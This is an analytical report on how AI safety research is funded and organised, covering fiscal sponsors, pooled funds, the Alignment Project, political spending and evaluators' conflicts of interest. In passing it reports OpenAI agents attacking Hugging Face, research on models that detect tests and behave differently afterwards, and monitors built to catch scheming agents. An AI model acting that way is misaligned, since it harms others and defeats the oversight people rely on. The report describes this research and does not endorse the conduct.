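Tides Center makes a much stronger claim for sponsorship. It says a well-run independent nonprofit can expect to spend 20–30% of its revenue on administration and overheads. On revenue of $500,000, that would be $100,000 to $150,000, compared with $45,000 for Tides' own 9% fee. But Tides has an interest in the comparison because it sells sponsorship, and overheads can include rent and management time, which a sponsored project may still have to pay for.

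The cheapest option may not provide the same services. Code for Science & Society's *Fiscal Sponsorship Fees* lists an annual independent audit and the spreading of deposits so that federal insurance covers up to $5m. The four researchers might not buy an audit themselves, and $500,000 in one ordinary bank account would be twice the standard insurance limit.

Very small groups may not need a sponsor. A commenter on *How to accelerate your new EA organization* recommended that American groups expecting $50,000 or less register their own charity with a short tax form. This can take a few months, but it avoids a sponsor's percentage fee. Our four researchers would need the longer form. A sponsor could accept their grant much sooner, which may matter more than saving $15,000 for a project with 12 months of funding.

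### Shared offices

Shared offices save small teams from signing a lease, but people value them at least as much for the people they work alongside. Constellation in Berkeley and the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) put researchers from different groups in the same building. Catalyze Impact thanked LISA's office staff for their help with its pilot incubator.

The finances of Mox, a shared office in San Francisco run by Manifund, suggest that desk fees won't cover the cost of such a place. Manifund's *Mox, a coworking events space in SF* reports that six weeks after opening in 2025, Mox had about 40 members paying a total of $8,000 a month, or $200 each. Its basic plan was to support about 150 members for roughly $120,000 a month, or $800 each, so fees of $200 would cover a quarter of the cost. Mox later asked donors for $450,000 for 2026, or $37,500 a month, so it must have expected higher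 fees, lower costs or other income as well.

A donor who pays for an office subsidises everyone in it, including people whose work the donor might not have funded directly. That may be good value if a chance conversation starts an important project, but it's hard to know how often this happens or whether the same people would have met anyway.

Offices also concentrate the field in a few cities. Catalyze's pilot was open to founders from anywhere, but at least six of its 11 organisations listed London or the San Francisco Bay Area as a base. A seventh, in Germany, expected to move to the Bay Area. BlueDot moved its headquarters to San Francisco in 2026 and was building a campus there for more than 200 people. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* describes an experiment with offering co-working space in its new London office.

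Some funding now depends on being at a hub. Manifund notes that Foresight strongly preferred applicants who would work in person at its San Francisco or Berlin hub, though it has added a community site in Cape Town. Someone in Warsaw can use Ashgro remotely, but they will hear about fewer jobs because employers in the field often hire generalists through personal connections.

### Computing power

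Researchers who run experiments on AI models also need computing power. Mehta spent about $30,000 on it in one month, while BlueDot's Rapid Grants average about $3,000. Anyone can rent computers from a cloud provider, so the main obstacle is usually money. But setting up large experiments also takes skill, and a shared services organisation could employ specialists to do it for many groups.

On 14 October 2026 NVIDIA promised British researchers $250m worth of computing over five years, or $50m a year, for work on the safety and security of AI agents. MATS gives each fellow $24,000 of computing, so $50m would supply about 2,080 fellows, roughly the number that research fellowships worldwide expected to train in 2026. A few large experiments could use up that amount much faster.

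Most of the computing is for the wider British safety and security research community. Some will support Imperial College London and two university-led labs, BOLD and SOFAIR. NVIDIA describes BOLD's work as helping AI systems learn, adapt and operate alongside people, and SOFAIR's as exploring new open-source designs for AI. Such work could make AI easier to study but could also make AI more capable, so not all of the $250m should count as support for AI safety.

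The $250m is also NVIDIA's own valuation of the computing time, which can't be used to pay salaries. NVIDIA plans to deliver it through its cloud partners in Britain, which have a commercial interest in the arrangement. *250 Millionen US-Dollar*, a German news report from wallstreet-online, said the choice of providers and the technical and commercial details were still open. Until NVIDIA settles them, a small group can't sensibly plan experiments around the offer.

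### What a sponsor may refuse

A sponsor is liable for what its projects do, so it has good reason to limit them. *How to accelerate your new EA organization* warns that sponsors may restrict spending, hiring, travel and events. Sponsors vary a lot in how much they interfere, and Northeastern University School of Law's *Nonprofit QA Resource Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025) advises projects to look for one that supports work in their field. That should help, though a sponsor that understands AI safety can still restrict a project for fear of a lawsuit.

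More Light, the whistleblower-protection group in Catalyze's pilot, said that a person it was helping and witnesses supporting them had faced intimidation and cyberattacks. A cautious sponsor might well reject such a project because a company with far more money could sue. The project probably needs experienced lawyers and administrators more than most do, but may have to find them on its own.

Ashgro can't support candidates for election and can spend only a limited amount on influencing legislation. These rules apply to American charities, so a policy group with its own charity would face them too. But Ashgro's projects share a single spending limit, so if one spends a lot on lobbying, the others may be able to spend less.

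Even a funder can have this problem with its sponsor, which is partly why the Long-Term Future Fund closed. A sponsor's caution can therefore affect projects that never applied to that sponsor.

### When a shared provider fails

Sponsored projects also share one another's legal risks. Suppose a sponsor holds $500,000 for each of 20 projects, and one of them loses a lawsuit for $3m. Even if all of that project's money goes towards the damages, the sponsor still owes $2.5m. If insurance and the sponsor's own reserves don't cover that, the sponsor could become insolvent while still employing the other 19 projects' staff, and those projects' money could be caught up in a legal dispute. Separate charities would cost more to run, but the lawsuit would threaten only one of them.

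When a donor goes bankrupt, its creditors might reclaim recent payments, as FTX's grantees feared. Under Model A fiscal sponsorship, the sponsor is the legal recipient of a project's grant, so any claim would be against the charity that also holds its other projects' money.

A provider can also close. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, set up the AI Safety Fund with more than $10m in October 2023, and the Meridian Institute administered it. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum took over the fund. According to Manifund, the fund announced more grantees in December 2025 but none in 2026, and it appears to be winding down. The fund had distributed most of its money by then, so Meridian's closure may have had little to do with this.

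The AI Safety Fund survived the change because the Forum was still there to run it. If a four-person project's sponsor closed, the project would have to find a new employer for its staff and another organisation to hold its grant, perhaps within a few months, while trying to continue its research.

Projects can lose a provider even when the provider stays open. One person who answered BERI's survey had left their organisation, no longer qualified for BERI's help and had to move their operations elsewhere. They said staying with BERI for longer would have been really useful.

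## Coordination between funders and organisations

Nobody is in charge of AI safety as a whole, so a team that loses its sponsor has to find out for itself who else offers the same help. Funders decide separately what to investigate, and organisations decide separately what to work on. This can waste money and effort. Two funders may investigate the same applicant, each may leave a project for the other to fund, or everyone may fail to notice that a job isn't being done.

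### Duplication, waiting and gaps

Duplicated work is the easiest coordination problem to find. When lukeprog reviewed the latest grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), he recognised many groups that Coefficient had already backed and was happy to fund generously. SFF's part-time evaluators had therefore spent some of their limited time on groups that Coefficient's staff already knew. *We're building grantmaking.ai* describes applicants also repeating work, giving five funders the same answers on slightly different forms and then explaining themselves again to each by email.

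It is harder to prove that funders wait for one another, but the five groups that Scott Alexander thought could each use another $10m may be an example. If such a group is looking for other funders, which was one of lukeprog's explanations, Coefficient has a reason to leave room for SFF, while an SFF evaluator who knows about Coefficient's support has a reason to fund a group with less money. Both decisions would be sensible, but the group would stay short of money. lukeprog also mentioned the reverse problem, where Coefficient has just approved a huge grant and other funders haven't heard about it. They may then pay for something the group no longer needs.

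The decline of the Long-Term Future Fund shows how a gap can go unnoticed. *A qualitative case for LTFF* had listed support for career changers and new researchers among the gaps the fund filled. The fund made far fewer grants in 2025, but *Funding*, a test copy of what seems to be AISafety.com's directory of funders, apparently from spring 2026, still listed it as open to applications at any time. The listing was accurate, since the fund didn't close until August. However, a donor who used the directory to look for gaps would have thought somebody was still making plenty of small, early grants.

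### Shared applications, databases and directories

The simplest remedy for duplication is to let applicants apply once. Lightcone Commons imports applications from Manifund, the Long-Term Future Fund and grantmaking.ai, and any foundation that joins can read them all. This saves applicants time, but it saves funders time only if they also share their notes, and each evaluator decides whether to do so.

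Grantmaking.ai is also trying to help organisations that are waiting for funders' decisions. Its staff build a profile of each organisation from public sources, and the organisation can then add how long its money will last, how much it wants to raise and where its applications to other funders stand. A donor could see, for example, that a group has three months' money left and no answer from Coefficient. But the profiles depend on busy people keeping them up to date, and a group that has asked five funders for the same $200,000 may not want each funder to know about the other requests.

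Public databases of past grants leave a lot out. Manifund points out that Coefficient's database omits Coefficient's grants to Resolution, Redwood and Tsimerman's institute. Manifund's database, Trace, has only 49 records for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which says it has made more than 150 grants. Most of the money in those 49 records is a single lump estimate. A donor who checks both databases could still offer money to a group that already has plenty.

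Manifund's funder bulletin lists how much each funder expects to give, how many staff it has, what it likes to fund, and whether it is accepting applications or donations. Manifund compiles the bulletin from websites, job advertisements and public announcements, and asks readers for corrections. The entries need constant updating. SFF's total for 2026, for instance, fell by about $1.4m in the two weeks after SFF announced it.

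A directory such as AISafety.com does something similar for the whole field. It can help a founder find similar groups before starting another one, but it's less useful for finding gaps. Ten organisations listed under one heading may all be doing the same thing while nobody is doing important related work.

Strategy meetings are held to discuss what the field should contain. The Coefficient grantmaker cb described a colleague working closely with Heron AI Security on a shortlist of pressing problems in information security. Heron then started programmes to address them. Funders could do this together on a larger scale. Such meetings leave little public record, so it is hard to know how often they lead to action.

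Even when funders agree on a gap, each may wait for another to pay. Jaan Tallinn has tried to prevent this with conditional pledges. According to Manifund, SFF is offering a prize of $5m to $20m to whoever starts a system in which leading AI labs inspect one another under independent supervision. Tallinn will give at least $5m, plus $1 for every $2 from other funders, up to another $5m. Funders who hold back therefore reduce his contribution too. If they give $10m in total, the prize reaches $20m.

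### Pooled funds

A pooled fund puts several donors' money under one set of decision-makers, who investigate each applicant once. The donors can't wait for one another to fund an applicant first, because they've already paid into the fund. The Tactical Opportunities Fund has raised more than $30m this way. Longview's Frontier AI Fund supported 18 organisations in its first nine months.

Donors give up control in return, and pools can also fund other pools. The Tactical Opportunities Fund is one of the Alignment Project's backers, so a donor's money may pass through two pools before it reaches a researcher. This is convenient, but it may leave both the donor and the researcher unsure who made the key funding decision.

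### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to fund research on making AI systems do what people intend and keeping them under human control. The project, which has 16 backers, started with £15m and had £27m by February 2026.

| Kind of backer | At launch | Joined by February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Government bodies | UK AI Security Institute, UK Research and Innovation, Advanced Research and Invention Agency, Canadian AI Safety Institute | Australian AI Safety Institute |
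| Companies | Anthropic, Amazon Web Services | OpenAI, Microsoft |
| Charities and donor funds | Schmidt Sciences, CIFAR, Halcyon Futures | AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Renaissance Philanthropy |
| Investors | Safe AI Fund | Sympatico Ventures |

OpenAI gave $7.5m (about £5.6m), a fifth of the total and nearly half of the £12m that arrived after the launch. The other backers' shares don't seem to be public. Partners can also contribute computing or invest in start-ups, so some of the support isn't cash. DIGIT, a technology news site, reported at the launch that the project would offer up to £5m in cloud computing credits.

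An applicant to the Alignment Project first submits a short proposal. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explains that institute staff called Research Sponsors judge the proposal on relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the team's ability to deliver. Shortlisted applicants spend a few weeks improving their proposals with a sponsor. A separate panel then assesses the full application, and a selection board makes the decision. Sponsors don't sit on the panel, because they might favour the proposals they helped to write.

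The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* also allows each backer to score applications by its own criteria. OpenAI doesn't seem to have done so. It wrote in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money wouldn't influence selection and would only fund additional projects that had already passed review. This is believable for the first round, since OpenAI joined when the process was well under way. In a later round, the scoring rule would allow a company to favour research that suits it.

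The project's expert advisers also have ties to its funders and grantees. Yoshua Bengio advises the project, and LawZero, the nonprofit he founded, won one of its grants. Schmidt Sciences has funded research by Bengio and another adviser, Zico Kolter. The advisers guide strategy and may have had no part in choosing grants. The institute says it considers conflicts of interest from the first review. Still, a coalition this broad may struggle to find advisers with no ties to any of its members.

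The first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, about 7.5% of applications. If the 60 projects shared the whole £27m, the average grant was £450,000.

LawZero is using its grant to develop Scientist AI, a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The components communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. The developers train the checker to have as little agency as possible, to reduce the risk that it deceives people or pursues hidden aims.

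Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the economics of rules and incentives to AI. Among other questions, they ask what happens when a developer can deliberately make a system forget things, which employers cannot do with human staff. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are working on an optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model during training. Their optimiser should follow a known probability distribution, which might let developers predict what kind of model they will get.

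The ELLIS Institute in Germany received enough funding for five researchers to work full-time for two years on whether models can detect when they are being tested. If they can, they might behave well in tests and differently afterwards.

This range of subjects is the best argument for the project. An economist at Yale might never have heard of SFF, but would recognise a government research grant and have a university to administer it. The terms suit small nonprofits less well because the institute pays monthly in arrears, so a new group without savings would need another source of money for the first month's salaries.

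The process was also slow. Applications closed on 10 September 2025 and the institute planned to decide in November, but the government didn't announce the awards until February. Some winners may have heard earlier, but a project with 16 backers was still no faster than SFF, which takes about five months.

The coalition may also have been less durable than it looked. In February, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second round that summer. By August, the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* said that applications had closed and a similar programme was unlikely in 2026. The institute expected to offer other academic grants, but these would be of little help to anyone who had been revising a rejected proposal for the next round.

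Philanthropic funding had grown much faster than the pool. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* put Open Philanthropy's 2024 spending on technical alignment and oversight at only about $12m, so £15m was a large sum at the launch. A year later, Coefficient's $160m grant to Resolution was more than four times the pool's £27m. Resolution's leader, Geoffrey Irving, was the institute's chief scientist when he promoted the Alignment Project at its launch.

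### The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund

Companies had started a pooled fund of their own in October 2023, the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund. The Forum's founders, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, all contributed to it. Meridian Institute's *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023) lists Tallinn, Eric Schmidt and two American foundations as the other donors.

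The AI Safety Fund was mainly meant to pay for new ways of testing models for dangerous abilities. Its founders kept some distance from the decisions, since Meridian would run the fund with help from a committee of outside experts, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*.

Meridian announced the first grants in April 2024. Late that year the fund asked for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content. It still hadn't announced the results in June 2025, when the Forum took over the fund because Meridian had decided to close.

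In December 2025 the Frontier Model Forum named 11 grantees, who had received more than $5m between them. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* says they were chosen from over 100 proposals. Apollo Research was to build monitors that detect scheming by AI agents, and SecureBio was to test whether agents can carry out tasks that could lead to large-scale harm. The Forum said it would spend the remaining money on narrow projects addressing urgent bottlenecks. In August 2026 its *AI Safety Fund* page had no later news. This fits other signs that the fund is winding down, although the Forum hasn't said so.

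The fund doesn't seem to have grown after its first year. The Forum described it as a "$10 million+" initiative in 2024 and still did in 2026, while the companies that paid for it became much richer. If the four companies had split the first $10m equally, each would have paid $2.5m, a third of what OpenAI later gave the Alignment Project.

One explanation is that better safety tests help all four companies, so each would like the others to pay for them. A pool stops donors from waiting for one another only after they've contributed, and someone still has to contribute next. But the founders may have always intended to give only once. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have since backed the Alignment Project, perhaps because research selected by a government is more credible than research selected by their own association.

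Meridian's closure also made the fund less independent, because it left the Forum, an association of AI companies, managing money meant for independent tests of those companies' models. There is no sign that the Forum chose lenient researchers, and Apollo and FAR.AI, another grantee, both look for faults in AI systems. But a researcher who hopes for a second grant may hesitate to publish embarrassing findings. A government-run pool reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since the AI Security Institute relies on the companies for priority access to their best models.

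This is only one small fund, and an administrator's closure could have interrupted any pooled fund. A company-owned fund would probably last longer if its members promised yearly contributions in advance and couldn't withdraw them after an awkward result.

### The case for independent funders

People who distrust coordination think some of this duplication is worth paying for. New projects are hard to judge, and even careful funders will turn down good ones. If funders make different mistakes, an applicant misjudged by one can apply to another.

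Suppose 100 good projects each apply to five funders, and each funder wrongly rejects half of them. If the funders' mistakes are independent, the chance that all five reject a given project is 0.5⁵, or about 3%, so about 97 projects get funded. If the five funders share a single decision, only 50 do. If each investigation takes ten hours, the separate funders spend 5,000 hours and the coordinated ones spend 1,000. Investigating separately therefore takes 4,000 more hours, a little over two working years, and gets about 47 more good projects funded.

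By the same arithmetic, independent decisions make harmful projects more likely to be funded. Suppose there are also 20 harmful applications, and each funder approves 10% of them by mistake. Five funders that share one verdict would support two of them, while five that decide independently would support about eight, because each application needs only one approval (1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%).

Real funders are between these extremes. SFF and Lightcone Commons already share donors and some evaluators, and Coefficient supplies more than half the field's money. According to lukeprog, Coefficient also advises dozens of other AI safety funders, some of which can give billions. An applicant who fails to convince one Coefficient grantmaker may therefore lose several possible donors without knowing it.

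Shared information can have the same effect unintentionally. A grantmaking.ai profile that mentions a refusal from Coefficient would probably make the next donor more cautious, even if Coefficient refused only because it had no time. Praise spreads too. *We're building grantmaking.ai* expresses the hope that a new donor will quickly find 15 projects that several trusted people think are excellent. If those people have read one another's reviews, the donor may be counting one opinion several times.

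Funders could avoid much of this by sharing facts about a group early but waiting to share their judgements of it. The group's budget, savings and existing grants are the same whoever looks them up, so there's little value in five people doing it separately. Each funder could then write down whether it thinks the group's plan is any good before seeing what the others think.

Evidence of misconduct is an exception. If Coefficient learns that an applicant lied about their last project, withholding that from SFF doesn't make SFF's judgement usefully independent.

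### What would decide between more and less coordination

Funders could find out how much their judgements differ by scoring the same applications separately and comparing the results. If they nearly always agree, four of the five investigations in the example above are a waste. If they often disagree, somebody should follow the projects that one funder supported and the others refused. If those projects do about as well as the ones every funder liked, telling other funders about a refusal would do serious harm if it led them to turn down good projects too. If the projects mostly fail or cause trouble, funders should tell each other about refusals much sooner.

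Lightcone Commons has applications from several sources, so it could count how many people applied to more than one funder. It would be harder to measure how often funders wait for one another, but organisations could report in a survey how often a funder turned them down because it expected another one to pay.

The Alignment Project may offer the best test of the drawbacks of pooled funding. It rejected 41 shortlisted proposals after its own staff had helped to improve them, and some of those researchers have presumably found money elsewhere. In a few years, someone could compare their work with that of the 60 who were funded. If there is little difference, the pool's single decision turned away a lot of good research, and those 41 teams needed other funders who didn't already know about the rejection.

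## Objections to the growth of the ecosystem

People who ask for more money, more grantmakers, more founders or more coordination all want AI safety to grow. Some critics think this growth is already doing damage, or soon will. A few of them want AI regulated and fear that badly spent money will prevent regulation. Others think a handful of rich donors have paid for a movement the public never asked for, or that groups meant to watch AI companies are getting too close to the companies' owners.

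### Political money and backlash

In *The Flood* (July 2026), Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argued that American politics wasn't ready for the money it was about to receive from employees of AI companies. He thinks the money could do a lot of good by helping presidential candidates work out what to say about AI before 2028 and helping a divided Congress to act. But Washington has only a few AI safety advocacy groups with experienced political staff, and he thinks most of them follow the same strategy.

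If the new donors all fund those few groups, opponents will see one rich lobby and organise against it. Politicians may also avoid the subject, as Leicht says some candidates already have after conspicuous spending by the AI industry. Donors who foresee this may stay out of politics altogether, which he also thinks would be a waste.

His main example is the Great American AI Act, a draft bill from Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, the bill would give $100m a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that works on AI testing, and require the leading developers to hire licensed outside auditors. In exchange, it would stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, a restriction lawyers call pre-emption.

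Americans for Responsible Innovation, a safety advocacy group, responded with advertisements against Trahan. According to Leicht, the advertisements attacked pre-emption and ignored the bill's safety measures, and one ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children. He thinks it was defensible for the group to bet on getting a better deal later, as public concern about AI grew. The group also belonged to a broad alliance of child-safety groups, unions and populists, most of whom would never give up state laws for narrow AI safety measures. But a politician who cares about AI safety and disagrees with that alliance about privacy or copyright may now expect an attack advertisement for proposing anything new.

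Leicht's remedy is a different kind of growth. He wants more advocacy groups and more super PACs, which are political groups that can spend unlimited money on campaigns but can't give it to candidates. Together, these groups should be able to work with both parties and represent a wider range of views about regulation. Donors could then fund groups that share their views instead of settling for the closest match. He wants the groups built before the money arrives, which would take founders and experienced political operators, who are already hard to find.

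The Trahan example is weaker than it first looks. Leicht accepts that the bill was probably never going to pass, and Transformer explains why. House Democrats didn't want to give Republicans a win before the midterm elections, and Republican leaders had doubts of their own. Transformer also found AI safety advocates divided over the bill. Their opinions were evidently more varied than their advertising, which supports Leicht's complaint, because those who liked the deal seem to have had no comparable group to campaign for it. (Leicht liked it too, and says so.)

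A more serious reply is that opponents of restrictive AI rules are already spending heavily. Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes such rules, raised $125m in the second half of 2025 (Pigman, *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington*, AFP, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave it $25m, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders gave $50m between them. By October 2026 it was trying to influence at least 48 congressional races (Reuters, *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs*, 2026). In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20m to Public First Action, which supports AI regulation, less than a sixth of what Leading the Future had raised in the previous half-year.

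Eth explains in *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape* that super PACs of this kind help politicians who take the donors' side and punish those who don't, rather than trying to persuade voters about AI. The cryptocurrency industry did the same in 2024. If so, a politician who faces such money from only one side has a strong reason to give in, and opposing money may leave them freer to do what voters want. Leicht could accept this argument, since it doesn't require the safety money to go through one network.

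Openness about donors would also reduce the suspicion he worries about. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* criticises the safety side for relying on Public First Action, which doesn't have to name its funders. Leading the Future also funds a group that doesn't have to name its funders, Build American AI, but does most of its election work through the super PAC, which has to disclose its donors.

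AI company employees can avoid these groups by giving directly to candidates. Anthropic's staff had made 302 such donations, worth more than $880,000, by the end of March 2026, according to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. Candidates can spend this money as they like, so it may achieve more per dollar than a super PAC's advertisements. But the donations haven't obviously produced the variety Leicht wants, since the two recipients Transformer names, Alex Bores and Scott Wiener, are both Democrats who favour stricter rules.

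### Weiss-Blatt's map of the money

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture, objects to the movement itself. She has spent years documenting hundreds of groups that want strict regulation of advanced AI or a halt to it. Fortune (2025) reported that she traced much of their money to a small circle of effective altruist donors, including Moskovitz, Tallinn, Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency Ethereum. She then put their spending at more than $1bn. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, cited her work when he claimed that public distrust of AI was manufactured.

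In October 2026 Weiss-Blatt published a map of the funding, totalling $2.879bn. That total combines four kinds of amount, so it is not the amount of money spent. The examples below are from the field in general.

| Kind of amount | Problem with adding it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Past grant | The recipient may not have spent it yet | Redwood's grant of more than $70m covers two years |
| Transfer between organisations | The same dollar can appear twice | BlueDot receives money from Coefficient and makes grants itself |
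| Recommendation | Nobody may pay it | SFF withdrew one after announcing it |
| Projection | The money may never arrive | Longview's $200m target for 2026 |

Counting each transfer of the same money can inflate a funding total. A donor could put $10m into a pooled fund, which passes it to a smaller grantmaker, which gives it to researchers. The three payments add up to $30m, but the researchers have only $10m to spend.

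Her total isn't absurd as a rough measure of current and expected funding. Manifund's figures for 2025 and its expected figures for 2026 come to about $2.4bn, though they also include some double counting. But about three-quarters of that was still only expected. Her map is better evidence that a few donors dominate the field, as people inside it have said for years.

Even an exact total of the spending couldn't show that anyone manufactured public opinion, because Redwood's experiments and Tsimerman's mathematicians cost a lot but persuade very few voters. To support her claim, Weiss-Blatt would need to isolate the money spent on persuasion and find out whether it changed people's minds.

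Some spending of that kind does exist. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects to make online content about AI safety and plans to spend $100,000 a month. Some of the videos are about how fast AI is improving or how oddly existing systems behave, and some of the creators mostly post about other things. It is still paid persuasion, and viewers have good reason to ask who paid. But the planned spending comes to $1.2m a year, about 0.04% of Weiss-Blatt's total. Other groups also pay for journalism and publicity, so the true share must be larger, though nobody seems to have calculated it.

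*How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an article in the conservative student newspaper The Stanford Review, claims that effective altruists planned a campaign for a government-imposed slowdown and used three events of 2026 to promote it. The events were the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models; the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher; and an open letter from 1,300 employees of AI companies. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter, and the Review traced their leaders and funders to effective altruism.

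Many of these connections are real, but not all of them matter much. Page Hedley of Guidelight, for example, was a director at Longview from 2024 to 2025, and the Review adds that Longview received $17.9m from the FTX Future Fund. That fund collapsed in 2022, so its funding is weak evidence about what Hedley did in 2026. Advocates seem to have had people and arguments ready when OpenAI's agents attacked, as most political campaigns try to, but they did not cause the attack.

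In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Zvi Mowshowitz replies to the charge with polls. Nearly eight in ten Americans in one poll wanted to slow or stop AI development, and 64% in another thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. The pollster David Shor found that AI's importance to voters had grown as much in one week, around the time of Coxon's resignation, as in the whole previous year, though voters still ranked it only 22nd out of 39 issues. Such a sudden jump looks more like a response to news than the result of years of grants, but funded groups may have helped spread the news.

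Mowshowitz also answers those who think AI companies promote fear of AI as marketing. He says the companies, Anthropic in particular, discourage their employees from discussing these risks in public, which would make little sense if they were using fear as marketing. This is a decent argument about the companies, but it has little bearing on philanthropists, and Mowshowitz evaluates grants for some of the donors in question.

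Critics of the industry also sometimes infer motives from money alone. The New Republic's *Trump Quietly Killed AI Safeguard After Accepting Millions* lists donations from AI executives and investors to Donald Trump's super PAC, including $25m from the Brockmans in September 2025. That December the government withdrew a proposed rule that would have made AI companies report their experiments. But Trump had already ended his predecessor's AI policies in January, before most of the donations on the list. The donors may have bought influence or rewarded a president who agreed with them.

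### Watchdogs and AI wealth

An evaluator has a conflict of interest when its funders own shares in the company it evaluates, because they lose money if it finds the company's models too dangerous to sell. The issue became more pressing in 2026, when OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. The grant in the title came from Coefficient in November 2025.

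Kevin Bass, who writes on Substack, made the accusation famous with a post on X that drew nearly five million views. He claimed that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help fund Coefficient and Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, and that both support METR, which evaluates Anthropic's models. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeated the claim without checking it. METR says it refuses money from AI companies, though they let it use large amounts of their computing for free to run tests.

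Bass's chain has weak links. Coefficient's money has come overwhelmingly from Facebook shares, and its chief executive, Alexander Berger, says the Anthropic shares didn't go to Coefficient. Tuna says in Forbes India's *Change agents* that she and Moskovitz moved those shares to a nonprofit partly to dispel any impression of a conflict. Neither they nor their foundation has a stake in OpenAI, so they had no financial reason to want a gentle report about the Hugging Face attack. If anything, an Anthropic shareholder might gain from a harsh report on the company's main rival.

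Moving the shares means that Tuna and Moskovitz can't profit personally, but they intend to put any large return back into philanthropy, so they can give away more if Anthropic does well. The stake was worth an estimated $500m in November 2025. Forbes later estimated, according to Protos, that it could be as much as 0.8% of the company. At Anthropic's listing valuation of $1.5 trillion, 0.8% would be $12bn, slightly more than the $11bn that Forbes India gave for Moskovitz's personal fortune. The real stake may be far smaller, but it may no longer be a minor part of the couple's giving.

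Tallinn's position raises similar doubts. According to the blog post *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, he is the main funder of SaferAI, which rates AI companies, and he led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. An Anthropic researcher also sits on SaferAI's advisory board and comments on its rating methods. The post acknowledges that three downgrades suggest SaferAI isn't simply being friendly, but objects that SaferAI publishes no policy on disclosing conflicts of interest, which would be compulsory in medicine for a similar arrangement.

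Funding ties can matter even if nobody falsifies a result. An evaluator that hopes for its next grant from Anthropic's staff may study problems the company can fix and not ask whether it should be building such models at all. Donors may also prefer evaluators whose conclusions they find reasonable. Someone reading every published report could miss both effects, because the awkward studies would never have been started.

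Most of the field's money comes from funders with financial ties to AI companies. In Manifund's figures, Coefficient, the OpenAI Foundation and SFF together account for about 71% of the funding expected in 2026 (1,314 ÷ 1,852). The OpenAI Foundation owns part of OpenAI, and the main donors to the other two have invested in Anthropic. Much of the money was made from Facebook and Skype rather than AI shares, but an evaluator would still struggle to find a large funder with no financial interest in how AI companies perform.

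Astralis comes closest. It refuses money from major AI companies and their employees, which removes the most direct conflict, and Manifund reports that it also turns down governments and political parties active in AI policy. However, the rule as described doesn't mention outside investors, and someone who invested in Anthropic in 2021 could care more about its share price than a junior employee does. An Astralis grantee might also get most of its budget from another funder. Astralis expected to raise about $100m in 2026, around 5% of the total, so most evaluators will also need money from other sources. It is considering work on the oversight of AI companies, where its independence would be most useful.

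Coefficient has chosen a different safeguard. In October 2026 it said that it and Good Ventures would by default keep no stake in the AI and biosecurity companies they invest in. They donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which buys bed nets. If Coefficient then funds research that leads to a law and the law hurts one of those companies, AMF bears the loss. AMF says Coefficient expects such investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027.

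The difficulty is that Coefficient also gives AMF cash. Coefficient Giving (2026) announced in August that it was providing $212m for AMF's nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Suppose it plans to give AMF another $200m, and AMF then sells donated shares for $100m. AMF needs less, so Coefficient could give it $100m in cash and spend the other $100m on something else. Coefficient would gain almost as much as if it had kept the shares. It could prevent this by promising to ignore the value of the shares when deciding on cash grants, but that would be an odd promise for a funder that tries to send money where it is most needed.

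The policy removes the legal ownership and probably most of the temptation, but some financial interest may remain. The words "by default" also allow exceptions. The older Anthropic stake seems separate, since Tuna and Moskovitz had already put it in another nonprofit. People at Coefficient who chose to invest in a company will presumably want to be proved right, whoever owns the shares.

The ban on lobbying and political donations by Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund is a narrower safeguard, and it also applies outside the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'*. Anthropic and its employees can still make political donations from their own money, as the company did in February. The ban also wouldn't stop the fund from paying an evaluator. Anthropic has promised more details about who will govern the fund, which will matter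 more if AI safety groups start applying to it.

Berger defends philanthropic funding on the grounds that somebody has to pay for scrutiny now. In Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, he said that governments move too slowly and that "you don’t necessarily want" the companies "regulating themselves". He has also pointed out that the American and British AI institutes have struggled to keep staff. These are good reasons for philanthropists to pay evaluators, but weaker reasons for philanthropists who own AI shares to do so.

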